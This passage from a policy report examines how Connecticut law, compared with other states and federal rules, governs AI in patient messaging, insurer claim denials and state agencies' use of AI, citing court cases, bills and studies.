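Malpractice law does much less to help patients find out that AI was involved. In *Duffy v. Flagg* (2006), the Connecticut Supreme Court limited the disclosure required for informed consent to a procedure's nature, risks, alternatives and expected benefits. It did not require doctors to disclose their past experience with the procedure. A court would probably not require them to disclose AI help with a message either, though it might require disclosure of a tool that added a significant risk of its own to a procedure.

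A malpractice suit also requires an injury. Before filing, the patient's lawyer generally needs a written opinion from a similar provider that there appears to be evidence of negligence. A misleading reply that causes two weeks of needless worry is unlikely to reach court. The state can discipline a doctor for negligent practice even if no patient sues, but such cases usually begin with a complaint, and patients can't complain about the use of AI if they don't know about it.

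### Federal rules on bias and medical devices

The closest thing to a bias-testing duty comes from federal law. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programs that receive federal money, as nearly every hospital and most doctors do. A 2024 rule, 45 CFR 92.210, applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include both AI and simple scoring charts if providers use them to support clinical decisions.

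Since May 2025, providers have had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the wider rule's gender identity protections but left these duties in place.

The duty to look for risky tools depends on the tools' inputs, which is a significant weakness. A kidney function formula that adjusts for race is easy to identify. A language model that reads a whole medical record has no list of input variables, but it can infer a patient's race or age from the notes. The rule's general ban on discrimination still applies to such a model, but a hospital could argue that it had no reason to examine the model. The rule does not require a statistical test, a notice to patients or a human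 reviewer.

The FDA's rules concern safety and effectiveness, and they apply only to software that counts as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision support software is not a device if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyze medical images, signals or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information about a patient, or general information such as clinical guidelines.
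3. It gives recommendations to a health care professional, not to a patient.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that the professional does not have to rely mainly on the software.

A program that marks possible tumors on scans fails the first criterion and is a device. The tool that drafted the potassium reply could meet all four if it shows the doctor which results and guidelines it used. If the hospital lets the tool answer patients directly, the tool fails the third criterion, although the FDA may choose not to regulate it if the risk is low.

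In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its interpretation of these criteria. Its 2022 guidance had treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. Under the revised guidance, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. More clinical AI can therefore reach Connecticut hospitals without FDA review, leaving the hospitals to do more of the checking. Even when AI software is a device, no general FDA rule requires doctors to tell patients about it.

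### Health data and profiling under the state privacy law

The Connecticut Data Privacy Act gives residents rights over the data that businesses hold about them and generally requires consent for the use of sensitive data such as a diagnosis. However, it exempts HIPAA covered entities and their business associates, as well as nonprofit organizations, so a typical nonprofit hospital is exempt on both grounds. An amendment from the Connecticut General Assembly (2025) shows that the Senate's 2025 bill would have deleted the nonprofit exemption but kept the HIPAA one. A separate law enacted in 2025 left nonprofits exempt, according to Byte Back's *Connecticut Enacts Significant Amendments to State's Data Privacy Law* (2025).

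For the potassium reply, these exemptions mean that the privacy law does not apply to the hospital, or to the AI vendor when it handles the record for the hospital. If the patient copies the result into a consumer health app, the app's maker will usually have to comply. The law has covered many more small businesses since July 1, 2026, as CBIA's *Connecticut Legislative AI, Data Privacy Updates* describes. Since that date, companies have also had to state in their privacy notices whether they collect, use or sell personal data to train large language models.

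The law also lets people opt out of profiling, meaning automated analysis of their personal data, when it is used in certain important decisions. A 2025 bill defines these to include providing or denying health care services (Connecticut General Assembly, 2025). The 2025 amendments extended the opt-out right beyond decisions made entirely by machine.

Few patients can use this opt-out right against their own doctors, because of the HIPAA exemption. It matters more for businesses outside HIPAA, such as a cash-only online clinic that never bills insurers electronically. If the clinic uses software to score a questionnaire and refuse a prescription, a Connecticut resident may have a right to opt out of the scoring. An app that only explains a potassium result neither provides nor denies care, so the right would not apply.

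### The attorney general's memorandum

Attorney General William Tong explained how existing laws apply to AI in a memorandum on February 25, 2026, three months before Lamont signed the act. The memorandum is not binding, according to CBIA's *AG Confirms Existing State Laws Cover AI Use* (2026). Privacy World's *Old Laws, New Tricks* (2026) reports that it covers civil rights, privacy, consumer protection and antitrust law, and that it lists health care among the settings where AI can lead to civil rights violations.

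Its main point for hospitals is that antidiscrimination laws also cover discrimination by software. The attorney general can enforce both state and federal antidiscrimination laws, so a hospital whose triage tool unlawfully disadvantages disabled patients cannot avoid liability by blaming the vendor. But these laws apply after someone has suffered discrimination and don't require hospitals to look for it beforehand. Patients can rarely detect it from their own treatment.

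The consumer protection part has limited use in clinical care. Privacy World lists penalties of up to $5,000 per violation of CUTPA, and the statute also lets people sue over a loss of money or property. But in *Haynes v. Yale-New Haven Hospital* (1997), the Connecticut Supreme Court held that CUTPA covers the business side of medicine, not professional negligence. An advertisement that falsely promises "a doctor writes every reply" could violate CUTPA, but a careless reply falls under malpractice law.

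The memorandum also covers data already inside AI systems. Businesses must still honor requests to access or delete that data, according to *Old Dog, New Tricks* (Charfoos and Reed, 2026). This duty comes from the privacy law, so the same exemptions for hospitals apply.

### The same reply in California and Texas

California and Texas both have disclosure rules for clinical AI, but they differ on whether a doctor's review removes the need to tell the patient.

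California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI for communications about a patient's clinical information. A written message must begin with a disclaimer that AI generated it and must explain how to reach a human. Neither is required if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message. The law does not cover administrative matters such as appointments and bills.

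Texas has two overlapping laws. Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis and treatment recommendations based on a patient's record. They must tell patients they are using AI and review the records it creates. House Bill 149, in force since January 2026, has a wider disclosure rule that covers AI used "in relation to" a health care service or treatment. The provider must disclose the AI use by the date of the first service, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. Both laws require disclosure even if a doctor reviewed the output.

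| What happens to the draft | Connecticut | California | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor reviews and sends it | No disclosure | No disclosure | Disclosure, probably under both laws |
| The system sends it without review | No disclosure, unless the system is an AI companion that could pass for a human | Disclaimer at the top and instructions for reaching a person | Disclosure; the lack of review may also breach SB 1188 |
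| It only offers a time for the repeat test | No disclosure | No disclosure | Arguable under HB 149 |

The Texas result is somewhat uncertain. Explaining an abnormal potassium level and recommending another test looks like diagnosis based on the patient's record, but a hospital could describe the tool as a writing aid. That argument is weaker under HB 149, although the law's disclosure clause refers back to a rule on AI that interacts with consumers, and a doctor's drafting tool does not interact with them.

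The timing of disclosure also matters. A Texas hospital could probably comply with HB 149 through a general statement in its intake forms, so a patient might sign a page mentioning AI in January and not connect it with the potassium reply in June. California requires the disclaimer on the message itself, but not if a doctor has reviewed the message, even quickly.

Colorado took a third approach. Its 2024 law, which Connecticut's 2025 bill closely resembled, required developers and deployers of AI used in important decisions, including those on health care services, to use reasonable care. Legislators postponed the law's start to June 2026, then replaced the law in May 2026. The replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, takes effect in January 2027. It drops the duty of care and mainly requires notices, explanations of adverse decisions, and opportunities for correction and human review. It is unlikely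 to cover the potassium reply, because that reply does not determine whether the patient gets care.

### Does it help to tell patients?

The best direct evidence on disclosure comes from a survey experiment by Cavalier and colleagues, *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2025). The researchers showed more than 1,400 members of a patient advisory group at Duke University's health system replies to imagined patient messages, whose subjects ranged from a prescription refill to a scan that might show cancer. AI had drafted some replies and humans the others, and the researchers varied what they told participants about who wrote each reply.

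Participants preferred the AI's replies by about 0.3 points on a five-point satisfaction scale. Telling them that AI wrote a reply lowered satisfaction by only about 0.1 points, and more than three-quarters were satisfied regardless of what they were told about the author. This undermines the fear that disclosure would make patients reject useful messages. But the participants were volunteers judging imaginary cases, and someone waiting for a real cancer result may react more strongly.

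In a later experiment, reported in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Reis and colleagues showed about 1,300 US adults advertisements for family doctors, some of which mentioned AI. Participants rated the doctors who used AI as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic, and were less willing to make an appointment with them. This was true even when the doctors used AI only for administration.

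Both sides can cite that result. Opponents of mandatory disclosure can argue that it would discourage doctors from using good tools. Supporters can reply that, under a voluntary system, doctors who disclose their use of AI lose patients to those who don't. The second argument seems stronger, because requiring every doctor to disclose removes the advantage of keeping quiet.

Disclosure does much less for safety. Neither experiment tested whether patients who know about the AI catch more of its mistakes, and few patients could tell that a reply had overlooked spironolactone. Doctors are better placed to notice such errors, but *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Patient Portal Messaging in Primary Care* (Biro et al., 2025) found that they often miss them. In a simulation, 20 primary care doctors were given AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. Only one doctor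 dealt with all four, and the doctors sent at least a third of the faulty drafts unedited.

In *The Effect of Using a Large Language Model to Respond to Patient Messages* (Chen et al., 2024), cancer doctors assessed GPT-4's draft replies to 100 simulated patient questions. They judged that about 7% of the drafts could cause severe harm if sent unedited, usually because the drafts understated the urgency. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but that may also make doctors less watchful.

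These findings weaken the reasoning behind California's exemption, which assumes that a message reviewed by a provider is as reliable as one the provider wrote. But they do not show that a disclaimer would make reviewed messages safer. The case for California's rule is strong for messages that nobody reviews, because patients need to know that no clinician has seen the answer and how to reach one. For reviewed messages, the main reason to disclose is honesty toward patients. To prevent the potassium mistake, a hospital would do better to insert known errors into some drafts and measure how many its doctors catch, which no law in the three states requires.

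## AI in health insurance decisions

Public Act 26-15 leaves private insurers' use of AI in utilization review, prior authorization and claims to insurance law, so it does not require an insurer to test software that recommends denials or to tell patients about it. The companion rules probably do not apply to an insurer's chatbot that tells members whether their plan covers a scan, because they exclude customer service. Legislators tried to add AI rules to insurance law in 2025 and 2026 but failed both times.

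### How software can lead to a denial

Suppose a doctor in New Britain orders an MRI for a patient with back pain and new weakness in one leg. The weakness may mean that something is pressing on a nerve, in which case the scan shouldn't wait. Software can affect the insurer's decision at several points, and similar tools operate during and after care.

| Stage | What the software can do | How it can contribute to a denial |
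|---|---|---|
| Intake | Extracts the diagnosis, symptoms and past treatment from the doctor's records | It misses the leg weakness, which appears only in a scanned note |
| Triage | Approves requests that match the insurer's criteria and sends the rest to a nurse or doctor | Reviewers see only the requests that failed, and may come to expect a denial |
| Review | Summarizes the record, recommends a decision and drafts the letter | A hurried reviewer accepts the recommendation without opening the record |
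| During care | Predicts how long a patient will need a nursing home or rehabilitation | The insurer stops paying on the predicted date |
| Claims | Compares the billed service with the diagnosis after the care | The insurer refuses payment, or pays for a simpler service |
| Appeal | Sorts appeals and drafts replies | The second reviewer relies on the same faulty summary |

Downcoding means paying for a simpler service than the one billed. For example, a doctor might bill for a complex office visit, and the insurer might pay the rate for a routine one because its software classifies the listed diagnosis as minor. The patient has already received the care, so the loss falls mainly on the doctor or hospital.

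Insurers often point out that their software only approves requests and leaves denials to people. This is a real safeguard, but the software can still contribute to denials. If it overlooks a patient's leg weakness, for example, a request that should have been approved in seconds goes to a reviewer with a summary that omits the best reason to approve it.

### What reporters, courts and regulators have found

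The best-known case involves Cigna, which is based in Bloomfield, Connecticut. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described PxDx, a system that compared tests and procedures with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. It sent mismatches to company doctors, who could reject them in batches. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

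Cigna replied that PxDx was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it applied to inexpensive tests patients had already received, so it did not deny anyone care. Both points seem fair, but patients could still get the bill. A rule limited to "AI" might miss the problem, since a lookup table and a doctor clicking "submit" were enough to deny claims. In March 2025, a federal judge in California allowed part of a lawsuit over PxDx to proceed. One issue was whether a batch sign-off counts as a decision by a medical director, which the patients' plans required.

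In November 2023, families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long someone will need care after leaving the hospital. They alleged that UnitedHealth used it to cut off nursing home coverage that patients in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, still needed. STAT, a health news outlet, reported that month that managers wanted employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the tool had predicted. UnitedHealth says the tool helps plan care and does not decide coverage.

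In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrode them, but let the claims for breach of contract and bad faith continue. The judge reasoned that the plan documents promised decisions by clinical staff, so a court could, without second-guessing Medicare's rules, examine whether UnitedHealth kept that promise. The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true.

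News reports often repeat the families' allegation that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. That figure is the share of appealed denials that were later reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If so, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and the other 9,980 denials would go unreviewed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate across all denials could be far lower than 90%.

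A random sample of denials provides a better estimate. In 2022, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services published a review of a sample of denials by the largest Medicare Advantage insurers during one week in June 2019. Doctors and coding experts found that 13% of the denied prior authorization requests and 18% of the denied payment requests met Medicare's coverage rules. Those rates are too high, but they are far below 90%. The inspector general attributed most of the wrong payment denials to mistakes by human reviewers and in the programming of claims systems.

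A Senate subcommittee led by Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut examined the same market in its 2024 report, *Refusal of Recovery*. It found that UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9% of prior authorization requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, as the company was automating more of its reviews. The timing is suspicious, but the figures can't show how many of the extra denials resulted from software.

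The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents state regulators, reported in May 2025 that 84% of the 93 health insurers it surveyed in 16 states used AI or machine learning in some part of their business. In an American Medical Association survey of 1,000 physicians, 61% feared that AI was increasing denials or would do so. This is stronger evidence of distrust than of denials, because a doctor who receives a denial usually cannot tell how the insurer reached it.

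Mello and colleagues (2026), writing in *Health Affairs*, describe an "arms race" in which providers now use AI to write requests and appeals while insurers use it to assess them. No study has yet given the same requests to reviewers with and without AI and checked both sets of decisions against the patients' records, so it is unknown whether AI makes wrongful denials more or less common.

### The rules that bind Connecticut insurers now

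On February 26, 2024, the Connecticut Insurance Department sent all licensed insurers a bulletin, *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers*. It is the only state document specifically about insurers' use of AI, and it closely follows a model bulletin the NAIC adopted two months earlier. Under the bulletin, insurers should have a written program for governing AI that makes senior managers responsible and includes testing and checks on systems bought from vendors. The bulletin also lists the records the department may request when it investigates or examines an insurer.

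A bulletin explains how a regulator interprets existing law and cannot create a new prohibition. This one calls on insurers to use AI in ways that comply with "all applicable insurance laws and regulations", according to the law firm Day Pitney's *Connecticut Insurance Department Adopts NAIC Model AI Bulletin* (2024). It therefore adds little protection for the New Britain patient unless a law already forbids what the insurer did. The bulletin also replaced an earlier notice on insurers' use of big data, and Day Pitney asks in its title whether the change is a softer stance.

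Connecticut added an annual certification that the NAIC model lacks. On the Connecticut Insurance Department's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* form, an insurer confirms that it has reviewed the bulletin and can check a box to declare that it uses no AI covered by the guidance. Only "domestic" insurers, those organized under Connecticut law, have to complete the form. Insurers from other states that sell policies in Connecticut must follow the bulletin but don't have to certify.

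The state's utilization review law offers more protection, although it doesn't mention AI. The Connecticut General Assembly's 2025 committee bill *An Act Concerning Health Insurance and Patient Protection* reprints the law's main sections. Each insurer must contract with health care professionals to run its review program and with "clinical peers to evaluate the clinical appropriateness of an adverse determination". A clinical peer is, broadly, a licensed professional in the same or a similar field as the care under review.

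An insurer that let software deny the MRI on medical grounds with no clinician involved would probably break this rule. The law is less clear about how much the clinician must do. It does not define "evaluate", set a minimum time or require the clinical peer to read the patient's record. The Insurance Commissioner could argue that 1.2 seconds is too short to evaluate anything. An insurer could answer that the clinical peer approved the criteria in advance and the software only applied them. The commissioner has the better argument, because the law requires an evaluation of the adverse determination, not just of the criteria.

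The rules on criteria may limit AI as much as the rules on reviewers. An insurer must use documented criteria based on sound clinical evidence and post them on its website. For mental health and addiction care, the criteria must come from named professional bodies or be consistent with theirs. A model trained on past claims to predict which patients will recover quickly has no written criteria to post. If an insurer stopped covering a patient's rehabilitation because of the model's prediction, the patient could argue that the prediction was an unpublished criterion. The insurer would have to show that its posted criteria justified the decision without the prediction.

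These protections apply to decisions about whether care is necessary or appropriate. They probably don't cover most downcoding, because the insurer accepts that the patient needed a visit and disputes only which kind of visit the doctor provided. Software can therefore do most downcoding on its own in Connecticut, subject to the doctor's contract with the insurer.

A patient who receives an adverse determination can appeal to the insurer, which must assign a clinical peer who had no part in the first decision. The peer must consider everything the patient submits, including material the first reviewer never saw. The insurer must also share any new evidence or reasoning with the patient before it decides, free of charge and early enough for the patient to respond. The New Britain patient could use the appeal to point out the leg weakness.

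If the insurer still refuses, the patient can generally seek external review, in which an independent organization makes a decision the insurer must follow. Public Act 26-69 amended the external review law in 2026. External review is the strongest of the current protections because the reviewer doesn't work for the insurer or depend on its software, but few people reach it. KFF, a health policy research organization, found that people with plans from the federal insurance marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023, even to their own insurer.

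### The 2025 bills

The bluntest of Connecticut's proposals came from Senator Saud Anwar, a physician. Senate Bill 447, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Prohibiting Health Carriers from Using Artificial Intelligence* (2025), would have barred health insurers from using AI "in the evaluation and determination of patient care". Read literally, the bill would have outlawed software that approves an MRI in seconds as well as software that denies one. But it was only a one-sentence proposal, which is common in Connecticut, and a committee would have written the actual rules if it had gone further.

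House Bill 5590 was narrower. According to its title on BillTrack50, it would have prohibited health insurers from using AI to deny claims. *Tracker*, the consumer group Public Citizen's list of bills on AI in coverage decisions, records both as failed, along with House Bill 5587 and Senate Bill 817.

Senate Bill 10, a wider insurance bill, came closest to succeeding in 2025. According to FastDemocracy, its original statement of purpose included a ban on using AI to make an adverse determination. The committee's more precise version would have barred insurers from using AI or any other algorithm "in lieu of a review by a clinical peer". Insurers could still have used software to read records, recommend denials and draft letters, as long as a clinical peer carried out a review. Existing law already required clinical peers to evaluate these decisions, so the clause would mostly have clarified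 that software could not take their place.

SB 10 became Public Act 25-94, but without that clause, so anyone who cites it as a Connecticut law on AI denials is relying on an earlier draft. The enacted text, published by the Connecticut General Assembly, covers subjects such as equal coverage for mental health care, insurers' rates, and time limits on coverage of anesthesia.

### SB 342 in 2026

The legislature's Insurance and Real Estate Committee tried again in 2026 with Senate Bill 342. As introduced, the bill would have prohibited insurers from using a software tool to downcode or deny certain claims, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's *Bill History* (2026). The Senate adopted two very different versions. On April 15, it adopted Senator Martin Looney's amendment to *An Act Concerning Health Coverage* (2026). On May 5, it adopted an amendment with five sponsors, including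 Looney and Anwar, that replaced the whole bill.

| | April 15 version | May 5 version |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic denial or downcoding | Only with a documented review by a clinical peer | Allowed |
| Notice | None required | To the provider within 10 days after the insurer processes the claim, with a clinical rationale |
| Appeal | No new right | Provider has 60 days, with an electronic option |
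| Reports to the Insurance Commissioner | None | Yearly from March 2028 |
| Stated consequence of a breach | Counts as an unfair insurance practice | None |

The Senate passed the May 5 version that same day. That version would have let an insurer's software deny a claim with no human involved, as long as the provider received an explanation. Nobody would have had to tell the patient about the denial or tell the provider that software made it.

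The drafting suggests haste. The notice had to describe the process "for a health carrier to appeal such claim", although the provider is the party with a reason to appeal. The reports had to give the number and percentage of claims that software had downcoded, but the text did not clearly require a count of denials, which matter more to patients. Even so, the reports would have been the first regular public measure of automated claim decisions in Connecticut, and the commissioner could have used them to decide which insurers to examine.

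SB 342 reached the House calendar on May 6, the last day of the session, and has no recorded action after that. House members had filed seven amendments. One, from three representatives, would have replaced the bill's text with a requirement that providers follow accepted standards when coding their claims. That requirement reflects the insurers' complaint that some providers bill for more complex services than they deliver.

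Some of SB 342's earlier provisions became law when the Connecticut General Assembly moved them into Public Act 26-68, a 745-page act. They cover the cost of infusions, a study of issues such as surprise ambulance bills, and contract terms that prevent insurers from steering patients to cheaper providers. None of them concerns software, so Connecticut appears to have no statute that specifically limits private insurers' use of AI to deny care or payment.

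### How five other states regulate AI denials

By late October 2025, Public Citizen's tracker listed five states that had enacted laws on AI in coverage decisions. California's SB 1120 took effect first, in January 2025. Texas's and Maryland's laws took effect that fall, Nebraska's in January 2026, and Arizona's in July 2026.

| State | May AI deny care alone? | Who must review? | What must the insurer disclose? |
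|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | No specific AI rule | A clinical peer | Review criteria, but not the use of AI |
| California (SB 1120) | No; it may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity | A physician or other licensed professional competent in the clinical issue | Its use of AI, in written policies available on request |
| Arizona (HB 2175) | No, in effect | The insurer's medical director, individually and with independent judgment | Nothing about AI |
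| Maryland (HB 820) | No; it may not deny, delay or change care | A physician, or a panel that includes one | Reports to the regulator on whether AI played a part in adverse decisions |
| Nebraska (LB 77) | Not as the sole basis for denying, delaying or changing care | A physician | Its use of AI, to the regulator, providers, members and the public |
| Texas (SB 815) | No, and it may not make an adverse determination even "partly" | Reviewers working under a physician's direction | The source of the review criteria, in the denial notice |

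All five states would forbid the simplest abuse, in which software rejects the MRI and no clinician looks at the request. They differ more on a case that is probably much more common, in which the software recommends a denial and a doctor spends three minutes on the record and agrees. California allows this if the doctor really makes the decision and the software considered the patient's own history, not just data about similar patients. Nebraska allows it too, because the recommendation was not the sole basis for the denial. The answer in Texas is less clear, because the insurer would argue that the doctor made the whole decision, while the patient could reply that the software made part of it. If the patient is right, Texas insurers can safely use AI only to approve requests and handle paperwork.

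Arizona's wording seems the most useful for sign-offs like Cigna's, even though it regulates the doctor's conduct and not the software. A medical director who rejects 50 requests with one click has not reviewed them individually, whether a language model or a spreadsheet produced the list, so regulators don't have to decide what counts as AI, and insurers can't avoid the rule by renaming their tool.

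Nebraska's law requires the most public disclosure, but a general website statement that an insurer uses AI wouldn't help the New Britain patient much, since most people could assume that by 2026. None of the five laws clearly entitles a patient to a denial letter explaining what the software recommended and what information it used, which the patient would need to correct the omission of leg weakness. Maryland's reports may be more valuable over time because they let the regulator compare insurers.

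### Why state rules miss many employer plans

Even a strict Connecticut law would have left out the large share of workers in self-funded plans, in which the employer pays the claims itself and hires an insurer to handle the administration, instead of buying insurance that pays them. KFF's 2024 survey of employers found that 63% of workers with employer coverage were in self-funded plans. Many don't know it, because their card may carry the Cigna or Aetna logo under either kind of plan.

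The federal Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) treats the two kinds differently. It overrides state laws that "relate to" employee benefit plans but makes an exception for laws that regulate insurance, so Connecticut can control the policies that employers buy. It also bars states from treating a self-funded plan as an insurer, so the exception doesn't extend to those plans. The state's rules on clinical peers therefore apply if the New Britain patient's employer bought a policy, but generally don't if the employer funds the plan itself.

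States have tried to reach self-funded plans by regulating the companies that administer them. In *Rutledge v. Pharmaceutical Care Management Association* (2020), the US Supreme Court let Arkansas regulate how much pharmacy benefit managers pay pharmacies, even for self-funded plans, because the law affected costs and did not dictate how plans were run. Connecticut might have argued that a limit on downcoding also regulated payments to providers. A rule on who may deny care would be much harder to defend, since deciding claims is a central part of running a plan.

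Workers in self-funded plans still have some federal protection. When they appeal a denial that involved medical judgment, the plan must consult a health professional who took no part in the initial decision, and most plans must also offer external review. But federal rules do not require a clinician to make the initial decision. Workers in self-funded plans, who are about two-thirds of covered workers, therefore have weaker protection against automated initial denials than workers whose employers bought insurance in Connecticut.

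### Arguments over a human reviewer

Anwar's stated aim for SB 447 was "to safeguard patient access to testing, medications and procedures". An insurer saves money when it refuses to pay, and software lets it issue thousands of refusals at almost no cost. When a doctor had to spend ten minutes on every denial, the cost of that time discouraged weak ones.

The Connecticut Hospital Association made a similar case in *SB 342, An Act Concerning Health Coverage* (2026), supporting clinical peer review "rather than a sole reliance on artificial intelligence". It also wanted the law to presume that any care a provider orders is medically necessary, so that the insurer would have to prove otherwise. Hospitals have a financial interest here because they lose revenue when insurers deny or downcode claims. In 2025, the association had asked for a full exemption from the AI rules in that year's Senate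 Bill 2. The two positions are compatible if AI is riskier when used by a company that profits from denying claims, but a hospital's software can also harm patients.

The business association CBIA argued against the April version of the bill in *Healthcare Bill Rekindles Cost Concerns* (2026). It described automatic downcoding as a standard practice that prevents overpayment, catches coding errors and speeds up claims. It said that reviewing each case manually would slow payment and require more staff. It estimated that eliminating automatic downcoding would cost $113 million to $125 million a year in the fully insured market and $202 million to $223 million in the self-insured market, and said that employers would pay through higher premiums.

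These estimates probably overstate the cost. The April version would have let insurers continue automatic downcoding with a documented review rather than eliminating it. Nearly two-thirds of the total comes from self-insured plans, which CBIA notes in the same article that ERISA generally prevents states from regulating. The law would not have forced an insurer to change its system for every customer, though an insurer might do so to avoid running two.

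CBIA's argument is stronger than its figures. Checking whether a billing code matches a visit is often routine, and it isn't obvious that a specialist's time is well spent on a $40 difference. SB 342 treated such checks like the refusal of an entire claim. A bill limited to denials on medical grounds would have cost less and been easier to defend.

For medical denials, insurers say they already do what the bills would require. In June 2025, dozens of them pledged through their trade group, AHIP, that medical professionals would continue to review every request they declined to approve for clinical reasons. They also promised that, by 2027, they would issue at least 80% of electronic prior authorization approvals in real time when the request included the necessary documents. If insurers already keep the first commitment, a law requiring the same thing would cost them very little. It would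 mainly let the Insurance Commissioner penalize those that break that commitment.

It is unclear whether a human reviewer prevents many wrongful denials. Cigna already used doctors as reviewers, and in Biro and colleagues' simulation, even doctors with no financial reason to agree with the AI often missed its errors. Requiring a clinician to sign each denial therefore does little unless someone checks how the clinician works.

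The Insurance Department could do some of this without a new statute, because it can already request records during an examination. It could ask how long reviewers spend on each denial and how often they reject the software's recommendation. If a reviewer agrees with the software 99.9% of the time, either the software is excellent or the reviewer isn't checking its recommendations. To find out which, the department could have independent doctors read the records for a random sample of denials, as the federal inspector general did for Medicare Advantage.

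## AI used by state agencies, including Medicaid

Connecticut also pays for health care through Medicaid (called HUSKY in Connecticut) and provides it through state psychiatric hospitals and UConn Health, the state university's medical center. The act goes further for state agencies than for private insurers and hospitals. Section 38, in force since October 1, 2026, restricts how state agencies use and buy AI, and § 37 expands the public inventory of their AI systems.

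### Rules for using and buying AI

Under the enacted text, a state agency may use AI in delivering a public assistance benefit only if it follows the standards of the Office of Policy and Management (OPM), which writes the state's technology policies, and the Department of Administrative Services (DAS), which runs the state's computer systems. The same condition applies to any function that will materially affect people's rights, civil liberties, safety or welfare. It also binds "any entity acting on behalf of a state agency" and has no exemption for tools that agencies already used before October.

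The act does not define "public assistance benefit", but Medicaid is almost certainly one. Even if it were not, refusing someone a wheelchair would affect that person's welfare.

The purchasing rule is broader and covers all AI, even for office work. An agency may not authorize a purchase unless the AI's use complies with the same standards. The agency must also complete an impact assessment of the system's likely effects and risks and post it online at least 60 days before deployment. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research says these assessments go on the DAS website, but the act requires each agency to post them on its own website.

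Agencies may leave details that identify individuals out of the posted version. Section 38 has no similar provision for a vendor's trade secrets and no exception for emergencies.

Some of this builds on a 2023 law. Route Fifty's *AI Is Used Widely, but Lawmakers Have Set Few Rules* (2023) reports that concern about a tool that screened for at-risk children helped inspire that law. Since February 2024, the law, which FindLaw reproduces, has required executive agencies to assess AI systems before using them. The assessments are meant to prevent unlawful discrimination, and agencies don't have to publish them. Section 38 adds a publication requirement for purchased systems, mentions contractors, and also applies to the courts, the legislature and public universities.

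### The state's AI policy

Section 38 sets no accuracy or safety tests, so its strength depends on what OPM and DAS require. Their main document is the State of Connecticut's *Policy AI-01 AI Responsible Use Framework* (2024). It calls for a yearly review, but in late November 2026 OPM's *Policies* page still listed the February 2024 version.

The policy requires an impact assessment before a new system goes into use and another every year. Assessors place the system in one of four risk tiers. In the "high" tier, a human keeps authority over all consequential decisions. In the "severe" tier, the agency should presume it cannot deploy the system without full human control, peer review and the approval of the AI Board, a group of state officials.

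Several of the policy's prompts suit health care well, including whether a system seems to harm any group disproportionately, whether people will review its errors, and whether the agency can switch it off. Before buying a system, an agency must also check that it clearly explains its outputs, especially in areas such as health and benefits. But the policy sets no maximum error rate, and it lets a vendor assess its own product.

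Outside review is limited too. A subcommittee examines high-risk proposals, but the State of Connecticut's *AI Board and Governance* describes it as consultative, and the policy leaves the final decision on human involvement to the agency. The state's *AI in Connecticut State Government* describes the board as having experts in technology, law, policy, ethics and security, but does not mention clinicians.

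The policy forbids employees to enter protected health information into large language models, on the grounds that anything entered "becomes public". This was a sensible precaution for free chatbots in early 2024, but hospitals can now use language models under contracts that protect patients' data. Read literally, the rule would stop a doctor at a state hospital from using a language model to draft a visit note.

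The policy calls for the AI Board to set up a procedure for exemptions. According to the State of Connecticut's *Considering AI for Your Agency?*, the state approves particular uses of a tool rather than the tool as a whole. For example, it currently approves ChatGPT only for use with publicly available data.

### The inventory and the health systems it lists

Section 37 requires DAS to complete an inventory of state agencies' AI systems by December 31, 2026, and every year after that. The law already required each system's name, vendor and uses, whether it makes or informs decisions, and whether it had an impact assessment before use. The act adds three items:

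- the date of the last impact assessment
- whether the system can access personally identifiable information
- its known risks to residents, communities and state employees

DAS has to provide all of this information only "to the extent practicable based on available data". The inventory does not have to show how often a system makes mistakes, how many people it affects, or whether the personal information it uses is medical.

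The Connecticut Department of Administrative Services' *AI Inventory*, an undated web page, lists 28 systems. The open-data version, the State of Connecticut's *Executive Branch Artificial Intelligence System Inventory*, was modified on December 8, 2025. None of the systems on the web page diagnoses patients, recommends treatment or decides Medicaid coverage. No entry names the Department of Social Services (DSS), which runs Medicaid, or the state's mental health or public health departments. The Department of Developmental Services appears once, for a polling tool. Health agencies may use the general products listed for "multiple" or "all" agencies, such as Microsoft's Copilot and LexisNexis identity checks.

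The list is weak evidence that the state uses no health AI, because agencies seem to have interpreted the questions narrowly. Only one system, the security product CrowdStrike, is marked "yes" in the column on decisions. But the list includes a program that looks for fraud in claims to the state treasurer and another that scores students' written answers, and both seem at least to inform decisions. An agency that read the question this narrowly would also answer "no" for a tool that reviews Medicaid requests. DAS can correct this because the act now requires it to establish definitions and reporting standards for agencies' answers.

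### "Incidental and not determinative"

Section 38 does not cover any "cybersecurity tool, data analytics tool or system" where AI is "incidental and not determinative". It is unclear whether the condition about AI applies to the whole list or only part of it.

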